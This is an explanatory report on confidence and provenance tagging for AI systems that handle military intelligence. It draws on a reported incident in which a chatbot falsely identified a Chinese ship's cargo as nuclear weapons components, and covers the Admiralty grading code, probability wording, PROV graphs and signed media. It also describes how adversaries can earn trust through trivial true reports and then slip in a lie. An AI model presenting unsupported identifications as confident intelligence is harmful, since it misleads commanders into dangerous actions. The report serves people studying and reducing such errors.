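# Confidence and provenance tags for AI models working with incomplete, deceptive and noisy military data

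## What the two tags are and why military data need them

Military intelligence consists largely of claims about things that nobody on its own side can inspect up close, such as what a ship carries, what stands behind a fence or whose aircraft caused a radar echo. Analysts assemble these claims from satellite pictures, intercepted communications, informants, news and public posts, and armed forces now use AI models for part of the work. Each claim can have two tags. A confidence tag shows how likely the claim is to be true, in numbers or in words with fixed meanings. A provenance tag records which sources the claim rests on and what people or programs did to the information from them.

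On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), about a false intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined open-source (public) material with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other transmissions. It wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence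 report, and sent the report out. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another person said military aircraft were in the air, according to the passage of CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials stopped the operation only when they went back to the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's error.

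All of this comes from anonymous sources, four of them for the central story. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one, but that may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that no one has disclosed what checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew of the mistake. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the manifest intelligence originated, did not answer CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times ran as *Flawed AI-linked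 intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

At least eight other outlets retold the story, but they don't independently confirm it, because every one of their articles leads back to CNN and the same few people. The copying also introduced small changes. In Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot itself drew on signals intelligence in government holdings, while in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed that material in. A provenance tag is meant to reveal both the shared source and the changes.

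A provenance tag on the ship report would have listed the chatbot as a step between the manifest and the conclusion. An officer could then have asked early whether any collected document named the material or whether the identification first appeared in the chatbot's answer, a question officials asked almost too late. The report's layout discouraged that question because, as Schuler observes, the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. But the tag could not have shown that the identification was false, because the record of sources and steps would have been identical if the same chatbot had identified the cargo correctly from the same files.

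A low confidence tag, set by someone who had checked the evidence, might have stopped the aircraft from taking off, but it would not have shown where the fault lay. If the chatbot had set the tag, the process that got the cargo wrong would also have estimated its own accuracy, and a high figure would have made matters worse. A careless confidence tag can easily create false confidence. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of a similar problem in nuclear decision-making, where AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

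The ship error was probably not isolated. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and officials described no common set of rules for verifying AI output. According to Pentagon figures reported by TechRadar, more than 1.3 million personnel had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months.

### Missing, mistaken and planted information

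The data that reach a military AI system can be at fault in three ways, which need different remedies.

Incompleteness means that evidence bearing on the claim is missing. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. People familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed changes at the site and entered remarks about them in 2019, but in a tool not linked to that database (*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, 2026).

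The old record was out of date. The site had been part of a military compound years earlier, and studying the old entry more carefully would not have revealed the school. The remedy for incomplete data is to make a new observation or search for an existing one, and to keep confidence low until then. A provenance tag with a date on each source makes the gap visible. Gaps are also not random. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that analysts refreshed mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. The absence of warnings about a fixed site was therefore stronger evidence of the analysts' workload than of what was at the site.

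Minab also shows that people may not act on a warning even when the software displays it. According to CNN's sources, cited in Aydogan's article, the target-development platform already displayed alerts that records needed re-verification, and commanders in a hurry set them aside. Officials cited in the Los Angeles Times say instead that some Central Command staff expected Maven Smart System, software that fuses more than 150 data inputs for commanders, to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. The two accounts may concern different software. Only the investigation could settle that, and the Pentagon has not released it.

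Noise is error that does not depend on anyone's intention to mislead. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy Super Hornet jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other, as Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts. The ship's crew had mistaken a returning friendly jet for an incoming anti-ship cruise missile. Such an attack was plausible, since the Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing these missiles at the Navy for months, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* explains. Nobody had disguised the jets, and a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group saw "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others had treated as a missile.

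That officer's observation is an example of the standard remedy for noise, which is to compare a claim with an independent one. Two unrelated observers seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Further readings from the same instrument are less useful, because a fault in the instrument will affect all of them. From what has been reported, the chatbot's error about the Chinese cargo also counts as noise. The error arose during processing, and the original intelligence may have been sound, so a provenance tag has to cover how sources were handled as well as the sources themselves.

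Deception is error that an adversary produces on purpose, to make a false claim look true or a true one look false. Trevithick (2026), in *Chinese Cargo Ships Clandestinely Gather Signals Intelligence*, relays a report that China uses its commercial fleet to spy while the ships carry out normal trade. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether one of these ships is an ordinary freighter. Its manifest may be honest, its port calls real and its containers full. These observations are all accurate and all suggest that the ship is an ordinary freighter, but it is also collecting intelligence. More observations of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

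Agreement between sources is reassuring when the problem is noise, but it can be worthless when the problem is deception. Analysts then need evidence that the adversary would find hard to fake or hide, such as antennas on a freighter that no freighter needs. Adversaries also adapt. A faulty radar does not change its behaviour when an analyst learns to allow for it, but an enemy who discovers that analysts trust any two sources that agree will arrange to supply two.

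The three faults are hard to tell apart when the data arrive. If no radio traffic comes from a suspected base, perhaps nobody was listening, the receiver failed, or the enemy ordered silence. A system that classes all three as noise will treat the enemy's deliberate silence as a receiver failure.

### Probability, calibration and language models

A probability in a confidence tag is a number from 0 to 1 (or a percentage) that measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. A claim that one ship is carrying nuclear parts is either true or false, and nobody can repeat the voyage to see how often the parts turn up. A single outcome therefore cannot prove that a tag of 80% was wrong, because the tag leaves a 20% chance that the claim is false.

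People can check a batch of confidence tags by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the claims prove true. If the tags are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims tagged 80% will be true. If only 55 out of 100 such claims are true, the tags are overconfident, and a commander who trusts them is taking more risk than they indicate.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence tags useful. If 30 of every 100 suspected sites in a region hold a weapon, a system that tags every site 30% is perfectly calibrated there but doesn't help anyone choose among them. Useful tags must also tend to be higher for true claims than for false ones. Calibration also depends on which claims are tested. Tags that matched the outcomes for peacetime shipping may be far off in the first week of a war, when cargoes change and people have new reasons to lie about them.

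An AI system might get such a number from the probabilities that a language model computes as it writes. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, builds text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training on a vast body of writing has adjusted the model's internal numbers to make these predictions good, and further training steers the output towards answers that people find useful.

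The probabilities in that process apply to individual words. A high probability for the token that follows "the cargo consists of" may reflect strong evidence about the cargo or a common phrase. Estimating the probability that the whole claim is true takes further work, with methods that can fail. Current models get many facts right, but they can write in the style of an intelligence report equally well whether the content is right or wrong. The second use of AI in the ship case therefore improved the writing without adding evidence.

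Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* calls the chatbot's mistake a hallucination, the usual word for AI output that sounds credible but is false. The word doesn't specify the cause. The chatbot may have invented the identification, misinterpreted an ambiguous entry in the manifest, or repeated an error from a public source. No one has published enough to tell which. Each cause would need a different fix, and a record linking each statement in the answer to a passage in the input would help distinguish them.

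Such a record is easiest to start when the system uses retrieval, in which a search program finds documents and places them in the model's input for it to use in its answer. The system can log exactly which documents it supplied, but not as easily which ones shaped the answer, because a document may have no effect while the model fills in a detail from its training. The disagreement between Hindustan Times and The Indian Express matters here. If software fetched the signals intelligence, one would want to know what the search did not return, whereas if the analyst pasted it in, one would ask the analyst what was left out.

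### Site K

The following example is invented, because real incidents have too many unknowns to calculate with. A planner wants to know whether an air-defence battery (a unit of missile launchers with its radar and command vehicles) is at Site K, near where aircraft are due to fly. If the planner is wrongly told "no", an aircrew could be killed. A wrong "yes" could lead to a strike on whatever is really there.

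Three reports suggest that there is a battery at the site. A satellite image shows vehicles parked in the layout that a battery would use. In a radio intercept, a speaker mentions a battery there. A social-media post makes the same claim in similar words, but it appeared some hours after the intercepted transmission. Whoever wrote it may have overheard that transmission or be repeating someone who did.

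Any of the three faults could be present. The image may be weeks old and the battery gone. An analyst or an image-recognition program may have mistaken fuel trucks for launchers. Or the enemy may have set out inflatable launchers and staged matching radio chatter, in which case the image and the intercept are both products of the same deception.

A provenance tag on the claim "there is an air-defence battery at Site K" would list the three reports with their dates, record each step from photograph or recording to written claim, and mark the suspected link between the post and the intercept. If the post is a copy, counting three witnesses repeats the mistake of the reader who took eight retellings of CNN's story for eight confirmations. The confidence tag has to allow for possible copying and for the chance that the scene was staged. It also depends on separate judgments of each report, based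 on how sharp the image is, who was speaking on the radio, and who runs the account. Intelligence services have long recorded such judgments as a letter and a number.

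## How intelligence services grade reports and state confidence

The letter and number make up the Admiralty code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and which NATO doctrine still uses. The letter gives source reliability, meaning how far a source's record and access justify trusting it, regardless of the current report's content. The number gives information credibility, meaning how likely the report is to be true, which graders judge mainly by how well it fits independent information. Whoever processes the incoming report assigns both, then passes it on with a grade such as "B2" or "C4" to an analyst who often had no part in the grading.

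| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The grader chooses the letter from the source's history. Under NATO's 2003 standard, an A goes to a "tried and trusted" source, and an E to one the service has used before and found unworthy of any confidence. The grader chooses the number by comparing the report's content with what the service already has, regardless of the source's history. The grader gives a 1 only if certain that the earlier information came from a different source. If the grader can't guarantee that, but the earlier reports are numerous and good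 enough to make the claim likely, the report gets a 2. The lower grades depend on how badly the report clashes with earlier reporting, down to a 5 for one that contradicts it outright or departs sharply from the target's usual behaviour.

F and 6 come last in the table but are not the worst grades. F means that the service has never used the source, and 6 means that it has nothing to compare the report with. An informant whom the service has repeatedly caught lying gets an E. A first-time informant who works in the enemy's headquarters starts at F but may turn out to be the best source in the country, so it makes sense to find out more about an F source rather than discount what it says, as one would with an E source.

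Under doctrine, graders should judge a source's reliability and a report's credibility independently, because good sources can be wrong and bad ones right. Separate judgments also give some protection against deception. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that applies the theory of testimony to intelligence work, describes how an adversary can feed analysts a stream of true but trivial reports through one source and then slip in a single harmful lie. By then the source may have earned an A for reliability, so only the credibility number can flag the lie, and only if the grader based it on the report's content rather than the source's rating.

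### Grading the Site K reports

Suppose the satellite image of Site K arrives first. The team that interprets it has a good record but has mistaken trucks for launchers before, so the grader gives the team a B. No other report mentions the site, but the enemy keeps air-defence batteries in the region. The claim is therefore plausible but unsupported, and the grader marks the image B3.

The grader rates the radio intercept F2. The receiver works well, but the letter applies to the speaker, whom nobody has heard before, so it is an F. The speaker's remark agrees with the image, which supports a 2. A 1 would require certainty that the two have different origins, and the enemy may have staged both.

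The social-media post comes from an unknown account, so it also gets an F. The post may be a copy of the intercept, so the intercept can't corroborate it. But the image supports the post as much as it supports the intercept, so the post is also F2.

Each of these grades is defensible, but together they mislead. The grade "F2" doesn't show that the post may only repeat another report. If the grader then raises the image to a 2 because the intercept agrees with it, one agreement will have improved two grades, and an analyst who later combines them will count it twice. The code records a judgment about the source and a judgment about the report, but it has no place to record a link between two reports.

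The code also lists the letter and number side by side without combining them, so the analyst has to work out what they mean together. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that the letter acts as a likelihood (how probable the report is if the claim is true) and the number as a prior probability (how probable the claim was before the report came in). A service would have to combine the two to learn how probable the claim is now. The number also mixes the prior with further evidence. Grades 3 to 5 measure fit with earlier knowledge, but a 1 reflects confirmation by an independent source, which should enter the calculation separately from the prior.

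### What people do with the code

Most graders do not keep the two judgments separate. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) recounts a 1968 study in which Baker, McKendry and Mace examined reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half the reports carried any grades. Of those that did, 87% had a letter and number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were graded B2.

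Some of this clustering is legitimate, because reliable sources send more true reports. Samet points out that when a grader has nothing else to go on, the source's record is the best available estimate of the report's truth. Even careful grading would therefore put many reports near the diagonal, and "independent" can only mean that the grader should use separate evidence for each judgment. Three-quarters of all grades landing in one cell out of 36 is harder to excuse. Irwin and Mandel, quoted in *From Unreliable Sources*, call B2 the "accountability sweet spot" because it marks the report as valuable without making the grader sound overconfident.

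Training seems to help less than hoped. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course chose a different letter from the school's about one time in seven and a different number about half the time. Giving them a flow chart of simple questions did not help.

In Samet's own study of people who read the grades, 37 US Army captains near the end of a career course for military intelligence officers completed the same set of tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet had excluded another 12 officers for incoherent answers, so the results probably overstate how coherent a typical reader's answers would be.

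In one task, the captains decided which of two camps the enemy would attack, given one report about each. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, such as A3 against C1. The captains went with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When they assigned probabilities to all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, a number one grade worse lowered the probability by about 15 percentage points on average, and a letter one grade worse lowered it by about 7. They gave 75% to a report graded E1, which means the source is unreliable but other sources confirm the information, and 38% to one graded A5, which means the source is completely reliable but the information is improbable.

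The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two captains' rankings. But they disagreed on what probabilities the grades stood for. Depending on the captain, "fairly reliable" meant anything from 40% to 80%, and so did "possibly true". Readers can therefore take a shared ranking from the code, but not the shared probability that calibrated confidence tags need. The experiment also doesn't show that the ranking is right, because Samet measured how officers read the grades and didn't check how often B2 reports, for example, turn out to be true.

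Individual captains also contradicted themselves. Samet compared each captain's choices between reports with the probabilities the same captain had assigned. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews this work, reports that the two did not clearly match in a third of cases. In these cases, the captain had picked one report as likelier but had given both the same probability (counted as ambiguous) or had given the other report the higher one (counted as inconsistent). Samet's technical report describes the captains as relatively consistent, but that refers to their answers when they repeated the same task, not to whether their choices matched their probabilities.

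Another task tested how the captains understood F, the grade for a source whose reliability cannot be judged. Samet told them that a computer fault had deleted either the letter or the number from a grade, and asked them to estimate the missing half from the other. Ten treated the letter and number as unrelated. The other 27 expected the two to match, and they treated F as a bad grade. They thought a report from an F source was more than twice as likely to have been graded 5 ("improbable") as 1.

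### When the letter and the number disagree

A grade such as A5 or E1 ought to be the most informative in the system, since it shows that the grader found a conflict, but it might also be the hardest to interpret. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked analysts on two occasions how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate. Each analyst's two answers appeared to be closer when the letter and number agreed than when they conflicted.

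Kelly and colleagues, a team that included everyone who wrote the earlier paper except Irwin, then ran a larger test that undermined this finding. They recruited 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and Britain and 175 members of the public. Each person saw six grades with no report attached. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

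This time, answers were most consistent for grades whose letter and number moderately disagreed, such as A3 or C1. Among the analysts, they were least consistent for grades whose letter and number fully matched. The results differed from the earlier ones because the scoring changed. The older formula gave lower error scores to pairs of answers near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5, so matching grades appeared to have an advantage. Kelly and colleagues used a formula with a slight bias in the opposite direction. When they used it to rescore the earlier data from 57 participants, average error was 0.30 for matching grades, 0.20 for moderate mismatches and 0.23 for severe ones.

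A fairer comparison uses grades that people place at about the same point on the scale, so that neither formula can bias the result. In the earlier data, C3, whose letter and number match, had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. The matching grade again had the lower error, but only its difference from E1 was statistically significant. It is still unclear whether a clash between letter and number makes readers erratic, and the first result should not be used as evidence that it does.

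The experiments are clearer about which half of the grade people weigh more heavily, and it depends on the question. Asked how *accurate* the information was, the analysts rated E1 above A5, as Samet's captains had, but showed no preference when the letter and number conflicted less. Asked how *trustworthy* the same information was, they favoured the better letter in all three pairs. Members of the public favoured the better letter on trustworthiness in two of the three pairs and showed no significant preference on accuracy. A designer of displays for graded reports should therefore expect the heading above the grade to change how people weigh it. The weighting might also differ in real work, because analysts there see a report's content as well as its grade, while the participants saw only the codes.

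### Words for probability

The Admiralty code grades single reports. Intelligence services use a different vocabulary for the conclusions of a finished assessment, which draws on many reports. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets the rules. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), which analysts call ICD 203, ties each probability word to a percentage range. Britain has a similar list, the Probability Yardstick, which Defence Intelligence first developed in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. The current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

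| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
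| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The American and British lists can give different words for the same probability. If analysts put the chance of a battery at Site K at 42%, an American would write "unlikely" and a British analyst "realistic possibility", and a commander could easily act differently on the two. The British ranges have gaps between them, so a probability of exactly 50% has no word. The American ranges share endpoints, so 80% can be "likely" or "very likely". Detail is also lost because each word covers a range. An American estimate can fall from 44% to 21% and still be reported as "unlikely".

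Britain says it prefers words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the evidence allows. That is a fair objection to a single figure, but a range such as 50–65% would also address it. The better argument in the British guidance is that a fixed list of terms forces analysts to make a clear judgment instead of using phrases like "might happen", which suggest a judgment without committing to one.

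### Confidence as a second statement

Both countries ask analysts to state not only how probable an event is but also their analytic confidence, which is how well founded they consider the judgment. An analyst might write that a battery is probably at Site K and, separately, that confidence in this judgment is low because the only image is three weeks old.

Britain defines three confidence ratings, high, moderate and low. Analysts choose one using an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A written statement must explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The American directive is much less detailed. It allows confidence to be based on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of sources, and gives "high confidence" as an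 example, but it defines no scale. Its one firm rule is that a confidence level and a degree of likelihood must not appear in the same sentence.

Individual American agencies have filled the gap with their own criteria. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, examined guidelines from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, and found lists that mix the number of sources, gaps in knowledge, the potential for deception and the strength of inferences. It is hard to see how an analyst could combine all of these into one confidence level. Some are also poor guides on their own, such as the number of sources, since one decisive source can justify a firm judgment, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

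In a 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant the claim was about 90% likely, or that it was about 60% likely and most analysts thought this estimate was correct. There was little discussion at the time of which meaning was intended.

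### Can a near-certain judgment have low confidence?

Kelly and colleagues read American guidance as advising analysts to assess likelihood and confidence independently, and they think this advice is wrong. They give the example of an event that an analyst considers 99% likely. The true figure can be at most one point higher, and such a small margin of error on that side does not fit with "low confidence". They also cite experiments by Irwin and Mandel in which both analysts and non-experts treated probability and confidence as related.

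An estimate of 99% leaves little room for much lower probabilities, even though the margin below 99% is much larger than the margin above it. Suppose the analyst is unsure what the right probability is and arrives at 99% by averaging over the possibilities. Since none of them can exceed 100%, figures of 50% or less can have at most 2% of the weight. An analyst who gives them more weight than that should state a probability below 99%.

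The best reply to Kelly and colleagues is that confidence describes how easily new evidence would move the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this responsiveness to new information. Suppose two sites each have a 60% chance of holding a battery. Every available sensor has already covered the first site, but a satellite will pass over the second tonight, and its picture will probably push the estimate towards 20% or 100%. A planner should be more willing to wait in the second case, even though the probabilities are the same. The British guidance similarly says that confidence can explain a judgment's "susceptibility" to change.

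The search for Osama bin Laden shows how a decision can depend on responsiveness, or how much an estimate could change with new information. In the autumn of 2010, US intelligence officials suspected that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama asked them to look for more evidence. Estimates still differed widely: the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, at 60%. By spring 2011 the officials had run out of feasible ways to learn more, and each week of waiting raised the risk that the occupants would leave. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and this change was the deciding factor in favour of a raid.

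But the reply works far better for a judgment of 60% than for one of 99%. An analyst who expects tomorrow's evidence to lower an estimate should lower it today, so the average of tomorrow's possible estimates has to equal today's. An estimate of 60% can meet this condition and still have an even chance of moving to 20% or 100%. But if the estimate is 99%, the chance that new evidence will bring it down to 50% or lower is at most 2%, by the same arithmetic as in the previous objection. So Kelly and colleagues are right about the extreme case on this meaning of confidence too.

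Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish responsiveness from the reliability of the available evidence, by which they mean how far a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than on prior belief. Confidence in this second sense can still vary when the probability is 99%. A doctor can be 99% sure that a patient does not have a rare disease simply because almost nobody has it. After a battery of tests, the doctor might still say 99%, but with much more reliable evidence.

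In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that the agency was virtually certain a reactor at al-Kibar, in Syria, belonged to a weapons programme. But he reported the conclusion with low confidence, because the CIA had found no plant for reprocessing fuel and no work on a warhead. Bush decided against a strike, in part because the policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat. Hayden's two statements were consistent. He was nearly certain because the reactor had no other plausible purpose, but he stated low confidence to warn that the CIA had only inferred the rest of the programme. Similar reasoning from a government's past behaviour had misled analysts about Iraq.

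So the dispute is partly about what "confidence" means. A 99% judgment can have low confidence if the word means how much of the judgment rests on evidence about the case, but not if it means the width of the range around the estimate or how far the estimate is likely to move. The official scales combine these meanings in one rating, so a commander who reads "low confidence" can't tell whether to wait for more collection or ask for the assumptions behind the judgment.

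People seem able to distinguish the different meanings of confidence when each is stated explicitly. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security officials at the US National War College three hypothetical decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They randomly varied the stated probability by 15 points, for example between 60% and 75%. They also varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed and whether they expected their estimate to change. All four factors affected how the officials judged the proposals. When the analysts largely agreed, the officials' support for delay averaged 5.19 on a seven-point scale if the estimate could still change, and 4.31 if it could not.

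In a second experiment, 1,000 untrained people made political forecasts and rated each forecast on the three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the ratings differed in consistent ways depending on the question. Neither experiment tested whether the extra detail led to better decisions, but both weaken the argument that readers can handle only a single confidence level.

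### What a machine inherits

An AI system that learns to grade reports from past grades learns the graders' habits. On the reports from the 1968 exercise, a program that graded every report B2 would have matched the officers 74% of the time. A program that saw only the letter and chose the number of the same rank (A with 1, B with 2, and so on) would have matched them 87% of the time. High agreement with human graders is therefore almost no evidence that a system can judge a report. Developers would learn more by testing it on reports whose letter and number differed in rank, and more still by testing it on reports later confirmed as true or false.

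The software should store F and 6 as missing values. Converting A to F into the numbers 1 to 6 would rank an unknown informant below a proven liar and repeat the captains' mistake in every later calculation. Most statistical programs will accept this conversion without a warning.

A program could automatically raise a source's reliability letter each time one of its reports proves true, which fits how the 2003 NATO standard encourages people to think about reliability. An adversary could then earn an A by supplying a few dozen accurate reports on trivial matters. Counting only reports of similar importance would help, but *From Unreliable Sources* notes that there are usually too few of those to give a meaningful frequency.

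If the system outputs a word, its readers need to know which list the word comes from. Language models also learn to hedge from ordinary prose, where "unlikely" has no set probability range. Storing the probability as a number and generating the American or British word from it avoids both problems. Samet similarly recommended in 1975 giving each report a single probability of being true and recording the source's reliability separately.

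Analytic confidence is harder to automate because some of what it depends on is not in the reports. A program can test how heavily the judgment depends on the Site K image by removing the image from its inputs and measuring how far the estimate falls. To predict how far the estimate might move by tomorrow, the program would need the satellite's schedule and some idea of what a new image could show.

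A grade also applies only to the report that the grader saw. Suppose an officer had given the intelligence on the Chinese ship's manifest a grade of B2 before the analyst at Special Operations Command put it into a chatbot. The grade would have been fair, but the chatbot's summary could have kept that grade even though the chatbot had added nuclear components. Someone would have had to grade the summary separately, treating the chatbot as a new source with its own track record.

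## Recording where a claim came from

A provenance tag needs to show how sources are linked. A plain list would not make up for what the Admiralty code leaves out, because a photograph, a summary of it and a summary of that summary would appear as three items. The usual solution is a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, in which each arrow runs from an item to what it came from.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for such graphs called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three types of point. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a photograph, a document or a claim. An activity, such as translating a recording, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. One agent can act on behalf of another,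 so the graph can show that a program wrote a summary and that the analyst who ran it is still partly responsible.

PROV also distinguishes using something from deriving something else from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. PROV has no test for whether a derivation has occurred, so somebody has to decide by other means and record the result. A language model that receives ten documents has used all ten in PROV's sense, but its answer may derive from all, some or none of them.

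### Site K as a graph

The table shows the graph for the claim that there is an air-defence battery at Site K. Each row is an entity, and the third column shows where its arrows point.

| Entity | Activity that produced it | What it came from | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | Satellite pass | The scene at Site K | Satellite operator |
| Image report | Interpretation | Satellite image | Imagery team |
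| Radio transmission | Conversation by radio | Unknown | Unknown speaker |
| Recording | Interception | Radio transmission | Listening station |
| Transcript | Transcription and translation | Recording | Linguist |
| Social-media post | Writing and posting | Perhaps the radio transmission | Unknown account |
| Claim about the battery | AI summary | Image report, transcript and post | Language model, acting for the analyst |

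To check for copying, a program starts at each of the three reports behind the claim and follows the arrows back. The transcript leads to the recording and then to the radio transmission. The post leads through the suspected link to the same transmission, so the transmission is a common ancestor of both reports. The image report leads only to the image and the scene. If the suspected link is real, the claim rests on two lines of evidence instead of three.

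The program finds this only because the transmission has its own row. The transmission is the only source the two reports could share, since whoever wrote the post never heard the recording. An engineer might well start the graph at the recording, because that is the first file the system stores, but the graph would then show the two reports as unrelated.

The link is also only a suspicion. A copy can't come before its original, so times can rule out copying, but they can't prove it. An analyst could mark this arrow "suspected", because PROV lets users add their own attributes to arrows. PROV can also group statements into a bundle with its own author and date. A second analyst who thinks the post is independent can then record that view in another bundle without overwriting the first. According to the documentation of the prov software library, PROV describes provenance "as asserted", so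 a graph can be mistaken or forged like any other report.

*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) points out that software can follow such a graph back from a claim to what it rests on, or forward from a source to what depends on it. If the imagery team discovers that the Site K image has the wrong date, a forward search will find every summary and target list that used the image.

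The graph is much weaker against deception. If the enemy parked the vehicles and also staged the radio conversation, the image and the transmission share an ancestor, the order to stage them. Nobody on the analyst's side knows about that order, so nobody can add it to the graph. A search that finds no common ancestor shows only that no one has recorded one, so analysts shouldn't treat it as proof of independence.

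### Signatures on images

Somebody also has to show that the arrows are accurate. For an image, a digital signature can provide part of the evidence. The signing software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and combines it with a secret key to make the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A certificate from an organisation the checker trusts connects the key to a name.

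The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching signed histories, called Content Credentials, to pictures, video and other media. A camera that supports the standard can attach a signed record of the device and the time. If someone then crops the picture in software that also supports the standard, the software adds a new record that points back to the earlier one. The linked records form a small provenance graph stored in the file.

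A valid signature shows whose key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the content is true. If a camera photographs an inflatable launcher at Site K, the picture will still carry a valid credential. The recorded time is only as accurate as the camera's clock. The signature could also come from a stolen key or a faulty device. In 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon camera could turn an unsigned picture into a signed one. Nikon rightly revoked the certificates it had issued, but this also removed support for genuine pictures.

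A missing credential proves even less. Most cameras don't attach one, so most genuine photographs have none.

### Labels that stay with the data

Two NATO standardisation agreements (STANAGs) cover how to label data and keep the labels attached. STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, which gives the security policy, the classification and any limits on who may receive the data. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind metadata, such as this label, to a file or message. The label can be stored inside the file, in a wrapper that also contains the file, or in a separate record that points to the file.

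The binding can include a digital signature that covers both the label and the data. Software can then detect if someone has altered the document or moved a label to another document. Without the signature, a binding shows only that some system associated the label and the data, and anyone able to edit the record could have changed it.

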